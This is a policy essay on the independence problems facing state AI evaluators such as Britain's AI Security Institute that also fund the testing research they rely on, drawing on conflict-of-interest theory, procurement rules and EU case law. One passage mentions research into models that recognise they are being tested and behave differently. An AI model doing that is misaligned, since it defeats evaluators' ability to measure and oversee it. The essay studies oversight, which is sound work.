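# Independence problems when a state AI evaluator also funds the research it relies on

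## The public bodies that fund AI research and also test AI models

A state evaluator is a public body that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models and reports on their capabilities or risks, whether or not it has the power to regulate. Britain set up the first in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries that now have similar bodies, including France and Japan. Staff at these bodies test whether a model will help a user do things such as break into a corporate network or make a biological weapon, often before the company releases the model.

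In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge. In Britain, the state body that evaluates AI models also helps fund the research needed to improve those practices. An agency that does both chooses the research questions, funds the scientists, and later has to judge the quality of the work. Even honest officials can find it hard to make that judgement or to convince others of it. Drug, food and environmental regulators have funded science for decades and have faced versions of the same problem.

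### From a research priority to a test result

Five steps lead from the agency's first decision to the people who act on its findings.

1. The agency names its priorities, usually by publishing a list of questions it wants answered.
2. It awards money to researchers who propose to answer them.
3. The researchers deliver a method. This may be a set of exam questions, a simulated computer network for a model to attack, or a protocol for an experiment with human volunteers.
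4. The agency's staff use the method to test models.
5. The agency passes the results to those who decide: ministers, regulators, security services and the companies themselves.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes most of this route on its *Grants* page. It directs applicants to its own statements of the research it wants, offers those shortlisted a member of staff to help refine their proposals, and tells applicants that their work could feed into model testing and policy advice. The page shows that the institute has set up the route, but not how many funded methods have completed it.

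The agency's independence is at risk at several stages of its work. Setting research priorities gives it agenda control, the power to decide which questions and methods receive money. Awarding the money makes scientists depend on the agency, including some it may later want as reviewers. If the agency then adopts a method it funded, it is doing self-review, which means judging work that one designed, paid for or publicly endorsed. When it reports its results, ministers and companies that dislike them have a reason to pressure it.

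The legal form of a payment partly determines how closely an agency ties itself to a method. A grant supports work that the researcher carries out for a public purpose, and the agency mostly stays out of that work after making the award. A grant is investigator-initiated if the researcher also conceived the project and won the money in a competition judged by other scientists. A contract is a purchase in which the agency writes a specification, such as five hundred virology questions with expert answers by June, and the contractor delivers to it. A cooperative agreement supports the researcher's work, as a grant does, but agency staff take a substantial part in designing or running the project. US federal law has distinguished these three forms since 1977. British usage is looser, and the label on an award can mislead. AISI calls its awards grants, but its staff help shape proposals before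 the final decision and then hold regular progress meetings with the winners. In American terms, these awards would look much like cooperative agreements.

Some research involves no outside payment because the agency's own employees do it. Self-review is easy to spot here, since the people who designed the test and the people who run it have the same employer. Outside research looks more independent, and in one respect it is, because a university scientist can publish an awkward result without an official's permission unless the funding terms forbid it. But a scientist who wants another grant from the agency may be reluctant to publish such a result.

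### The main bodies in late 2026

| Body | Funds outside research | Tests models | Can compel or fine companies | Conflict between funding and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Yes | Yes | No | Exists in full |
| CAISSI (US) | No grants in its published mandate | Yes | No | Prospective |
| AI Office (EU) | Its parent, the European Commission, does | Has the power to | Yes, since August 2026 | Prospective, with the highest stakes |

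The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave AISI both jobs in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI was to evaluate advanced AI systems and to "drive" foundational safety research, partly by bringing in outside researchers. (It changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025.) The department also said that AISI would not regulate, declare any system safe, or be responsible for a company's decision to release a model. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. In the reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister did not commit to doing so and pointed to existing regulators instead.

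AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, but it has done well without that power. DSIT reported for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, had secured access agreements with the major developers and employed over 100 technical staff. In July 2026, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet announced the break-up of DSIT and the transfer of AISI to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that a minister told the Lords AISI would sit within the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office also houses a taskforce whose job is to drive AI strategy and unlock AI's benefits for growth, so the evaluator and the government's chief promoters of AI are now part of the same office.

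The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its mandate is to sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assess foreign systems and help write guidelines. The page does not list making grants. CAISSI has signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for sharing data securely, and NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Under this type of agreement, unlike the similarly named cooperative agreement,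 the federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but gives the partner no money.

CAISSI therefore does not yet have the full conflict, but it has a milder one because it both writes guidance on how to test models and tests them. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft practices for evaluating "uplift", or how much more a person can accomplish with a model's help. If critics later fault those practices, CAISSI will be judging its own work, whether or not a grant is involved.

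The American center funds so little research partly because its own budget is small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That ratio fits the £240 million that AISI received in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If the sum covers four years, it comes to £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would write the American center into law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. With ten times its present budget, the center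 could easily become a research funder, and it would be simpler to settle the rules before that happens. For now the center has more immediate problems. It has no permanent director, it has stopped publishing its research, and, according to the AP, its officials have been reporting informally to the White House.

Unlike AISI, the European Commission's AI Office enforces a law. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. It also runs Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, which funds AI research among other things. A conflict of interest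 would arise if the Commission relied, in a case against a company, on a test developed with EU research funding. The test would have greater consequences than anything AISI publishes, but the company could challenge the method in court, a form of outside scrutiny that AISI's advisory reports never face.

### Why governments put both jobs in one place

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, argued for a public tester in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying, "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework." This is a good argument, and it also applies with some force to an agency that judges research it has commissioned and funded. But there were practical reasons for the arrangement.

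The first reason was that few others were doing the work. DSIT noted that when AISI began, only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models. Most evaluation took place inside the companies that made the models, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. There is little market for the rest. A company will pay for a test that helps it sell a product or avoid a lawsuit, but nobody earns revenue from a test that mainly produces a public warning. DSIT expected AISI to take on research that industry was neglecting.

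Expertise was also scarce. The person best able to judge a proposal for a new biosecurity test is often the person the government would want to run it. A government that struggles to hire one such specialist will find it even harder to hire two and keep their work separate.

Another reason is that an evaluator needs first-hand knowledge of its methods. A test score can mislead in ways that only somebody who has built such tests will suspect. For instance, AISI's researchers study whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, in which case a reassuring score may mean very little. An agency that only bought finished scores might never think to ask about this. This reason seems the hardest to dispute, but it supports in-house research much better than it supports grants, because officials can learn how a test fails by building one themselves, without funding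 other people's.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against AISI funding research, because they are concerned about overstretched technical staff rather than independence. But AISI already gives grants and is one of the backers of The Alignment Project, a fund that awarded over £27 million in its first round.

### What a remedy has to cope with

Other regulators have found ways to manage this kind of conflict, but some of their methods will not work for AI evaluation because it differs from their work.

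One is speed. In the Lords debate on the end of DSIT, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko equated twelve months with three generations of frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported. AISI works at that pace. In April 2026 it released its findings on Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, six days after the company announced it. If an expert panel took a year to rule on a testing method, companies would already have replaced the models tested with it. Slow review can still be useful, since a method can outlast the models it was first used on. But a remedy that holds up every result until review is complete will probably be abandoned in the first urgent case.

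The pool of experts is also small, and its members move between companies and government. The AI Security Institute advertises that its senior staff include alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It pays staff below the senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many recruits had given up multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a government "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to return to industry. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, but the conflict of interest created by a possible future job at an AI company is harder to remove.

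Roles also overlap among researchers outside government. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners to review the methods of uplift studies, which are controlled trials of what people can do with and without an AI model. Two of its ten authors had helped run one of the largest such trials. This is not improper, and a review by people who had never run a trial would be less useful. A rule that barred everyone with a connection to the agency, the companies or the method under review might leave nobody qualified to serve.

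The last difficulty is access to unreleased models. Outside the EU, the developer decides whether to show such a model to a state evaluator, and in the autumn of 2026 it became clear that the developer's own government also has a say.

### The September 2026 access dispute

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and added that the developers were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Five months earlier AISI had been the only government body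 outside the United States to receive the original Mythos for safety testing.

The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could once again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The Straits Times interpreted the change as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The real gap was probably longer, since the request must have come before the first report, and the official had described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model.

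The companies are free to share with AISI again, but they still have no duty to do so, and another request from Washington could stop them. While they were not sharing, AISI had no power under British law to require it.

An evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to prefer tests they will tolerate and to hesitate to fund research likely to embarrass them. This is an inference from incentives rather than a finding about AISI, but rules on conflicts of interest exist to manage such incentives. Dependence on goodwill also makes doubtful results harder to check. In most sciences, the natural check is for a second laboratory to repeat the work. Here the second laboratory must ask the same company for access to the model, before release and perhaps with its safeguards switched off. The AI Office can require access by law and appoint outside experts, so it is better placed to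 arrange such a check than either AISI or CAISSI.

### When two tests disagree

In biology, a cheap test of AI models and an expensive one have suggested different conclusions. AI models do very well on written questions about laboratory work, and on some benchmarks they outperform human experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those scores carry over to the laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Only 4 of those 77 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI help.

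So few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect, and the participants with AI help did tend to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help). The result makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely but leaves a modest one possible, so both defenders and critics of written tests could fairly cite it. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026.

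Suppose a state institute named biological misuse as a priority some years ago and gave a university team a grant to write a question-based test of whether a model can assist with biological weapons. The institute announced the finished test publicly and has used it on every major model since. The latest model scores higher than specialists, and the institute has told ministers that the danger is serious. Then an outside group with other funding gives novices the same model in a real laboratory and finds that they do no better than novices with a search engine. The institute has to tell ministers which result to believe, but it has a stake in the answer because it chose the question, paid for the test and put its name to it. Several of the scientists best able to advise it also hold its grants. The company that made the model would much prefer the laboratory result to be right, and the institute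 will need that company's goodwill when the next model is ready.

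## What a conflict of interest is when the interested party is a public agency

Nobody at the hypothetical institute has taken a bribe or will earn more if the written test turns out to be right and the laboratory trial wrong. Its director might well say that the institute has no conflict of interest. Whether that is true depends on what the term means, and the people who write conflict rules for medicine, government contracts and European agencies do not all use it the same way.

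### Definitions

The usual definition of a conflict of interest in medicine goes back to *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, an article by a political philosopher (Thompson, 1993). The article describes a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the person has a professional duty to put first, such as a patient's health or the accuracy of a finding. The secondary interest is something else the person wants, such as money or recognition, and there is usually nothing wrong with wanting it.

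In 2009, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, adapted this account in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest. This definition requires only a risk, rather than Thompson's tendency to distort judgement, so a conflict exists even if the person goes on to judge with perfect fairness. The committee also extended its principles to institutions, including government health agencies.

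The US National Academy of Sciences defines a conflict of interest on its own review panels as any financial or other interest that clashes with a person's service because it "could impair the individual's objectivity" or could give somebody an unfair competitive advantage. The White House budget office quoted this definition as a benchmark for federal agencies in its bulletin on peer review, published in the Federal Register. The definition covers more than money, and it applies whether or not the interest actually affects the panel's work. But it concerns the people on the panel, not the agency that appointed them. The budget office did recognise that agencies acquire stakes of their own and advised them to seek review before they become "invested in a specific approach", though it treated this as a question of timing.

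The Institute of Medicine's definition is the most useful for a state evaluator because it covers institutions and does not depend on anyone making money. The evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of what AI models can do. The evaluator has a conflict of interest if its circumstances create a risk that something else it wants will distort that account.

### Bias, error, opinion and pressure

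Bias is an actual leaning in a person's judgement, while a conflict of interest is a situation that makes bias more likely. A person can have either without the other. The committee held that once a secondary interest has distorted a decision, it becomes a different offence, such as scientific misconduct, and needs different procedures.

An error may have nothing to do with anyone's interests. Suppose the institute's test overstates a model's danger because the model can answer the questions with textbook knowledge but cannot guide a beginner through laboratory work. A body with no stake in the test could easily have made the same mistake. The conflict of interest matters afterwards, when the institute has to decide whether to admit the mistake.

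Scientific opinion is harder to classify as an interest. A virologist who thinks manual skill is the main obstacle to making a virus will be inclined to believe the laboratory trial, and most people would call that expertise. But the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, has counted some opinions as interests. Its code, reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, covered clear public statements that others could reasonably interpret as prejudicial to an objective reading of the evidence. An official who had told ministers that the written test proved a serious danger might well fall under that rule.

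Political pressure differs from a conflict of interest in that it comes from outside the agency. A minister might ask the agency to soften a finding, for example, and the request can succeed or fail regardless of what the agency has funded. The two are connected, however, because an agency that worries about its budget has a reason to give in.

Two duties can also conflict, which the committee called a conflict of obligation. The institute may want to publish its questions so that other scientists can check them, but also to keep them secret because they would help somebody make a weapon. Either duty could reasonably come first, so a rule against secondary interests would not help the institute choose between them.

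The National Academies committee rejected basing conflict-of-interest policy on a person's good character or on the merits of the decision, although people accused of a conflict often ask their critics to consider one or the other. Outsiders can seldom establish an individual's motives, and the motives behind an institution's decisions are usually even harder to establish. Few of the people affected can judge the decision itself, and the experts who can may not be able to until after the harm has occurred. Many scientific decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side. The ministers in the running example face such a decision, and they need the institute's advice because they cannot settle it on the merits themselves.

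### What an agency might want

Reputation is the most obvious secondary interest. The institute has attached its name to the test, and if it withdraws the test, people may doubt its other work. Past public commitments make this worse, because the institute would have to correct what it has already told ministers as well as change its method. *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, from the World Association of Medical Editors, recognises the same problem in individuals and counts the tendency to favour positions they have already taken as a conflict.

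An agency also has a financial interest in its budget, even though no official pockets the money. It is hard to say which way this interest would push a state evaluator. Alarming results can persuade a government that it needs a larger safety institute, but reassuring results may be more welcome now that AISI has moved alongside the parts of government that promote AI. The agency has a reason to please whoever controls its funding, and what they want can change after an election.

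Loyalty to grantees is the remaining candidate for a secondary interest. Officials who have worked closely with a research team for two years may find it unpleasant to announce that the team's work was poor. The Institute of Medicine's committee counted favours to colleagues and students as secondary interests, and loyalty to grantees is similar.

Conflict-of-interest rules still usually focus on money. The committee said this is because money is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, not because it corrupts people more.

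### Should anyone call these conflicts?

Some researchers think that extending the term in this way does harm. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) opens with a Scottish tobacco case from 2005. The judge thought the cigarette company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. If a lifetime of research counts against a witness in the same way as a fee, every expert has a conflict of interest, and the term can't distinguish the dangerous conflicts from the rest.

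They proposed three rules of thumb for telling conflicts from ordinary interests:

- It is possible in principle to eliminate a conflict. A scientist can sell shares but cannot give up having trained as a chemist.
- A conflict pushes judgement in a predictable direction. Industry money tends to produce results that suit the sponsor, whereas an ambitious scientist can become famous on either side of a question.
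- A conflict can have effects well beyond one person and one occasion, as when the tobacco industry distorted a whole body of research on second-hand smoke.

Bero and Grundy accepted that personal relationships can create conflicts too, though they thought the effects rarely spread far. They also worried about whom a broader rule would exclude, citing an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had kept off advisory committees because of "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded no one for supporting a product. They preferred openness about beliefs and experience, with panel members writing statements about their own positions and organisers choosing people who disagree.

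Bero and Grundy were writing mainly about commercial money in medicine, but their rules give a fairly clear answer for the hypothetical institute. The institute could eliminate its stake in the written test by leaving either the funding or the judging to somebody else. The stake predictably pushes it to defend the test, and that would affect every model report that relies on the test and every minister who reads one. So the stake in a funded method qualifies as a conflict even under a definition designed to be narrow. The staff's general belief that AI is dangerous does not qualify, because they could not give it up on request. The budget is a borderline case because the direction in which it would push the institute is so uncertain.

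Other researchers reject the narrow definition. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, argued that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts. People will do a great deal for status or approval, and these motives mix with money, as when a drug company flatters a doctor by paying for expert advice. They pointed to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated out of scientific curiosity. They also argued that non-financial conflicts can be managed. For example, a committee member who has the disease under discussion can declare it and, if necessary, not vote. They seem right about motives, but they do not resolve the practical worry that a rule covering every strong motive would catch nearly everybody, and the pool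 of AI evaluators is already small.

The legal scholar Marc Rodwin took the narrow side in a published debate, *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues, 2018). He traced the idea of a conflict of interest to the law on fiduciaries, people who must act loyally for someone else. The law recognises conflicts with a person's financial interests and conflicts between duties or roles. For example, a doctor who enrols a patient in the doctor's own trial has two roles with different goals. An agency that both sponsors and judges a test is in a comparable position, so Rodwin's account may cover it without appealing to pride or ambition.

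Rodwin would leave intellectual bias to ordinary scientific debate, because scientists reveal their biases in what they publish and others can respond. This is sensible in most fields, but it works less well when an agency keeps its test questions secret and companies control access to the models.

More recently, the dispute has turned to whether anyone can say which interest is primary. In *Understanding “interests”*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) doubted that medicine has a fixed ranking of interests, since doctors also have duties to employers, colleagues and the public. They discussed the philosopher Christopher Mayes's example of an Australian fertility company whose code told doctors that their primary responsibility was to the company and its shareholders. Mayes feared that if such codes spread, nobody could identify a conflict of interest, because there would be no agreed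 duty for the money to conflict with. Wiersma and colleagues replied that two interests can conflict even if neither is ranked above the other.

That view is probably right logically, but an official who has to act needs to know which interest takes priority. This matters for AISI, given its new neighbours. If a government made AI growth one of the evaluator's own duties, the evaluator could defend a softened finding as a reasonable balance between two goals. A founding law or charter that put accurate testing first would rule out that defence.

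### Organisational conflicts in American procurement

US procurement law recognises that when a firm or non-profit wants a government contract, its other work can make its advice unreliable even if every employee is honest. Lawyers sort these organisational conflicts of interest into three categories. Three federal agencies defined them in a January 2025 proposed rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

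| Conflict | In procurement | In an agency that funds and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | The government has given one bidder useful information that its rivals lack | Agency staff tell one research team what the next funding round will favour |
| Biased ground rules | A firm helps write the requirements for a contract and may then compete for it | The agency defines what counts as a good test, and its own test is a candidate |
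| Impaired objectivity | A firm evaluates its own products, or a competitor's | The agency judges a test it paid for, or a study that contradicts it |

Unequal access fits only loosely, because the agency gives the unfair advantage and a researcher receives it. Biased ground rules fit better, especially for CAISSI, which both writes guidance and tests models. Impaired objectivity fits best. The reference to competitors is helpful because, in the running example, the laboratory trial competes with the institute's own test for the minister's belief.

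The proposed rule also contained some sensible limits. A contractor that has learned a great deal from earlier work has a "natural advantage", which is not necessarily unfair. Officials should not disqualify anyone on innuendo. They could accept some risk of impaired objectivity if the benefit outweighed it and they could manage the remaining risk, but they could not accept an unfair competitive advantage. By the same reasoning, an agency might sometimes let the team that built a test help assess it, provided somebody else supervised.

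These definitions are still only proposed. Congress ordered new definitions in 2022, but the government's 2025 overhaul of its procurement rules left them out. The Department of Commerce (2025), CAISI's parent department, told its contracting officers that later policy would address the subject. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the permanent rules proposed in June 2026 included Part 3 of the regulation, where the new definitions would have gone, but not Part 9, which contains the existing conflict rules.

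The overhauled Federal Acquisition Regulation therefore still requires officials to prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgement, and to prevent unfair competitive advantage. They may not hire a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". The regulation governs only contractors, so this rule would apply if CAISSI hired one of the bidders to compare bids for supplying AI tests, but not if CAISSI compared its own test with someone else's.

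### Legitimate doubt in European law

European Union law applies a comparable principle to public bodies. EU institutions must act impartially, and the Court of Justice distinguishes two sides of that duty. Subjective impartiality means that no official shows personal prejudice. Objective impartiality means that the institution provides enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about possible bias. A company that relies on objective impartiality only has to raise a legitimate doubt that the institution cannot dispel, without proving that anyone was biased.

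The Court applied this standard to the experts of the European Medicines Agency in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, decided in March 2024. D & A Pharma had sought approval for Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and the agency's medicines committee advised against it. When the company asked for a re-examination, the committee consulted outside experts, one of whom was a principal investigator for a rival product. The committee advised against the drug again, and the European Commission refused approval. The Court annulled the refusal. The expert's overlapping roles were enough to raise the doubt, so D & A Pharma did not have to show that the expert had favoured the rival.

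That expert had a link to a commercial product. An earlier judgment, *Dr. August Wolff v Commission* (2019), is closer to the case of an agency with no profit motive. The medicines committee had chosen an employee of Germany's drug regulator to lead its review of a hormone cream. That regulator had already refused to renew the cream's authorisation and was in litigation with the manufacturer over the refusal. The regulator stood to make no money from the review, but a finding that contradicted its position would have embarrassed it. The Court found that this raised a legitimate doubt.

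The European Commission's AI Office falls under this standard, but AISI and CAISI do not. A developer fined based on an EU-funded test could argue that the Commission had a stake in the test, as the German regulator had in its earlier decision. The developer might well lose, because funding a method is a weaker commitment than fighting a lawsuit, and EU courts allow one institution to combine several functions. Still, the Commission would be wise to have its guarantees ready before such a case begins.

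### The argument against combining the roles

The case against letting one agency fund tests and also judge them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agency has a stake in the methods it has funded.
2. The agency judges those methods.
3. Outsiders cannot readily check its judgement.
4. Therefore its findings deserve less trust than the same findings from an equally competent body with no stake.

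In the running example, the institute has more than its reputation at stake. If it abandoned the test, it would also lose a series of scores that allows it to compare new models with old ones. But an institute that had quietly funded twenty tests, and had since lost the staff who chose them, would have little reason to defend any particular one. The Institute of Medicine's committee suggested assessing a conflict's severity partly by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the amount of discretion involved. Discretion is a particular problem in AI evaluation because the field has few standard methods, and the committee observed that researchers who follow such methods leave less room for improper influence.

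The institute also judges the test, because ministers have asked it which result to believe. Ministers could ask another body instead, in which case the institute would still have a stake but would only give evidence.

Outsiders can check the institute's conclusion, and the laboratory team has already done so without needing the institute's permission. Checking the test itself is harder because the institute has good reasons to hide the questions. Developers might train models on them, and some would be dangerous to publish. The two studies also measure different things. A model's answers might help a trained biologist a great deal and a novice hardly at all, so both results could be correct. In the example, the institute would interpret the result, and a result as uncertain as that of the real trial by Hong and colleagues leaves much room for interpretation.

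The conclusion also assumes that a stake makes a judge more likely to go wrong. There is good evidence of this for commercial funding. Bero and Grundy cited studies in which industry funding shifted results towards the sponsor's product even after researchers had allowed for other biases in the methods. The evidence on non-financial interests is thinner, and an argument about public agencies has to rely on it. Even if a stake is a reason to trust the institute less, an equally competent body with no stake may not exist, and the institute's findings would probably still be more credible than a developer's tests of a model it wants to sell.

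How much to discount a finding also depends on whether it suits the institute. Ministers should ask for reasons in some detail if the institute decides that its own test was right after all, but they can more readily accept a decision that the laboratory trial was right, since the institute would rather not admit that.

The best reply to the argument is that an agency that pays for tests also suffers when they are misleading. A drug company can profit for years from a misleading trial, but the institute earns nothing from a misleading test, and if it gives ministers bad advice it will eventually lose its reputation and perhaps its budget. On this view, the institute has a much larger stake in being right than in any particular test, so it will judge more carefully than a panel of outsiders who bear none of the consequences.

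This is persuasive where failures come to light quickly. If a test shows that a model cannot break into corporate networks, and criminals use the model to do so the following month, the institute will have to explain itself. A needless warning about biological weapons would not be exposed in this way. If the institute warns of an attack, the developer adds safeguards and no attack happens, the outcome looks the same whether the warning was correct or needless. A missed danger could lead to a catastrophe that everyone would trace back to the institute, while a false alarm might do it no harm. So its interest in avoiding blame is not quite an interest in being accurate, and in this field it gives the institute a reason to keep the alarming test. The officials who approved the test would also be embarrassed to withdraw it now, whereas any blame for keeping it might come years later, when most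 of them had left.

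## Control over which questions are researched

The hypothetical institute acquired its stake in the written test when it decided what to fund, before there was any result to distort. It could instead have funded a laboratory trial with novices, or no biology research at all. Whatever it chose, ministers would later hear mostly about the dangers that the funded research could detect.

Choosing topics is the most visible way an agency controls the research agenda, but it also influences findings through the methods it prefers, the teams it allows to apply and the size of its grants. The Challenge Fund, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in March 2025, offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. The largest grant would provide about £1,300 for each of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, to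 cover eight weeks of laboratory space, materials and supervision. The same budget would easily cover a written test. AISI probably set the ceiling for ordinary financial reasons, and it has other ways to pay for larger studies. But the ceiling will tend to steer the fund towards written tests even if nobody at the agency thinks they are better.

Research funded by such grants can be biased by which questions go unstudied, even if every team is honest and every finding is correct. Checking the published results will not reveal this bias.

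### Undone science

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that campaigners or other civil society groups believe would benefit the public, but that funders and scientists have ignored or left unfinished (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010).

In one of their cases, people living beside refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana suspected that the pollution was making them ill. Campaigners gave them a cheap device called a bucket, which captures a few minutes of air, for instance while a plant is burning off gas. Regulators wanted a general picture of air quality, so they sampled for 24 hours every sixth day. Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. In 2001 campaigners announced that benzene near one Louisiana refinery had reached 29 times the legal limit. A state official rejected such comparisons because a sample lasting minutes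 cannot show that an average is too high.

The official had a point, and nobody disputed the chemistry. Both sides used the same laboratory method, and a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) laboratory had checked the bucket. But the residents wanted to know whether short bursts of pollution cause illness, and they could not learn that from the long-term averages that officials used. Shell also collected long-term averages when it began its own monitoring in one of the towns.

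A state evaluator could create the same problem with a scoring rule. If its official measure of biological risk is the share of written questions a model answers correctly, a careful record of a model coaching someone through a failed experiment would not count toward the score.

In another case, American and Canadian regulators assessed chlorine-based chemicals one at a time. Critics argued that regulators should judge the whole class, because there were tens of thousands of these chemicals and nobody could ever finish assessing them all. Frickel and colleagues call the one-at-a-time programme "undoable" science. Testing each new AI model separately may also prove undoable if companies release models faster than anyone can test them properly.

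Frickel and colleagues based their account on interviews and fieldwork, mostly in health and environmental science, and left open how far their conclusions apply elsewhere. Campaigners can be wrong about what is worth studying, and a funder with little money has to turn down some good ideas. In AI, there may be no campaigners to point out missing research. People who live beside a refinery can see the flare, but hardly anyone outside the companies and a few government bodies knows enough about unreleased models to notice that a study is missing.

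### The evidence that government money biases research

A broader accusation is that public funding pushes science towards whatever the government already believes. Wojick and Michaels (2015), in *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?*, a working paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, defined "funding-induced bias" as any scientific activity in which the prospect of funding influences the result in a way that benefits the funder. Of the fifteen practices they listed where it might occur, the first four come before any research begins: programmes with a slanted focus, calls for proposals on the wrong questions, biased review of proposals, and biased selection among them. They suggested that these biases could build on one another, so that a slanted budget leads to slanted projects and eventually to exaggerated news stories.

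Wojick and Michaels presented this as a framework for future research and made no specific allegations. They found very little work on the subject. Their search for articles from 2010 to 2014 with "federal", "research" and "bias" in the title returned nothing, although a title search is a crude measure.

Their examples come from climate science and show why bias in a research agenda is so hard to prove. They suggested comparing the funding for competing hypotheses. The US climate programme spent much more on the carbon cycle than on the influence of the sun, which they thought might be evidence of bias. But an agency that followed the evidence would also spend unequally, because the evidence that greenhouse gases are the main cause of recent warming is very strong. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported on a follow-up in which the pair analysed the wording of three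 years of the programme's budget requests and found almost no discussion of natural causes. That analysis has the same flaw, because nobody can call a budget biased without some independent view of what it should have been.

Researchers' own accounts are more informative, though they mostly concern pressure over results. An Australian team surveyed 105 researchers who had published studies on subjects such as smoking and nutrition, and one in five reported that funders had pressed them to delay, change or withhold findings, according to Scimex's *1 in 5 researchers say funders have tried to put a lid*. The true figure may be higher, since the survey could not reach anyone whose work was never published. Times Higher Education's *Government funders ‘suppressing health research’* (2021) reported that government agencies were far more likely to do this than companies or charities. But one in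 five of 105 is only about twenty people, too few to rank different kinds of funder with much confidence.

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* examined how lobbying by disease groups affected grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Lobbying influenced funding only through special grants that steer money towards particular diseases, which made up less than a third of the total. This suggests that an agency is more exposed to outside pressure when it names the research subject in advance, as AI evaluators mostly do, than when it lets scientists propose their own. Even so, the lobbying may not have distorted the science, because it was more likely to be associated with funding changes where the scientific opportunities were better.

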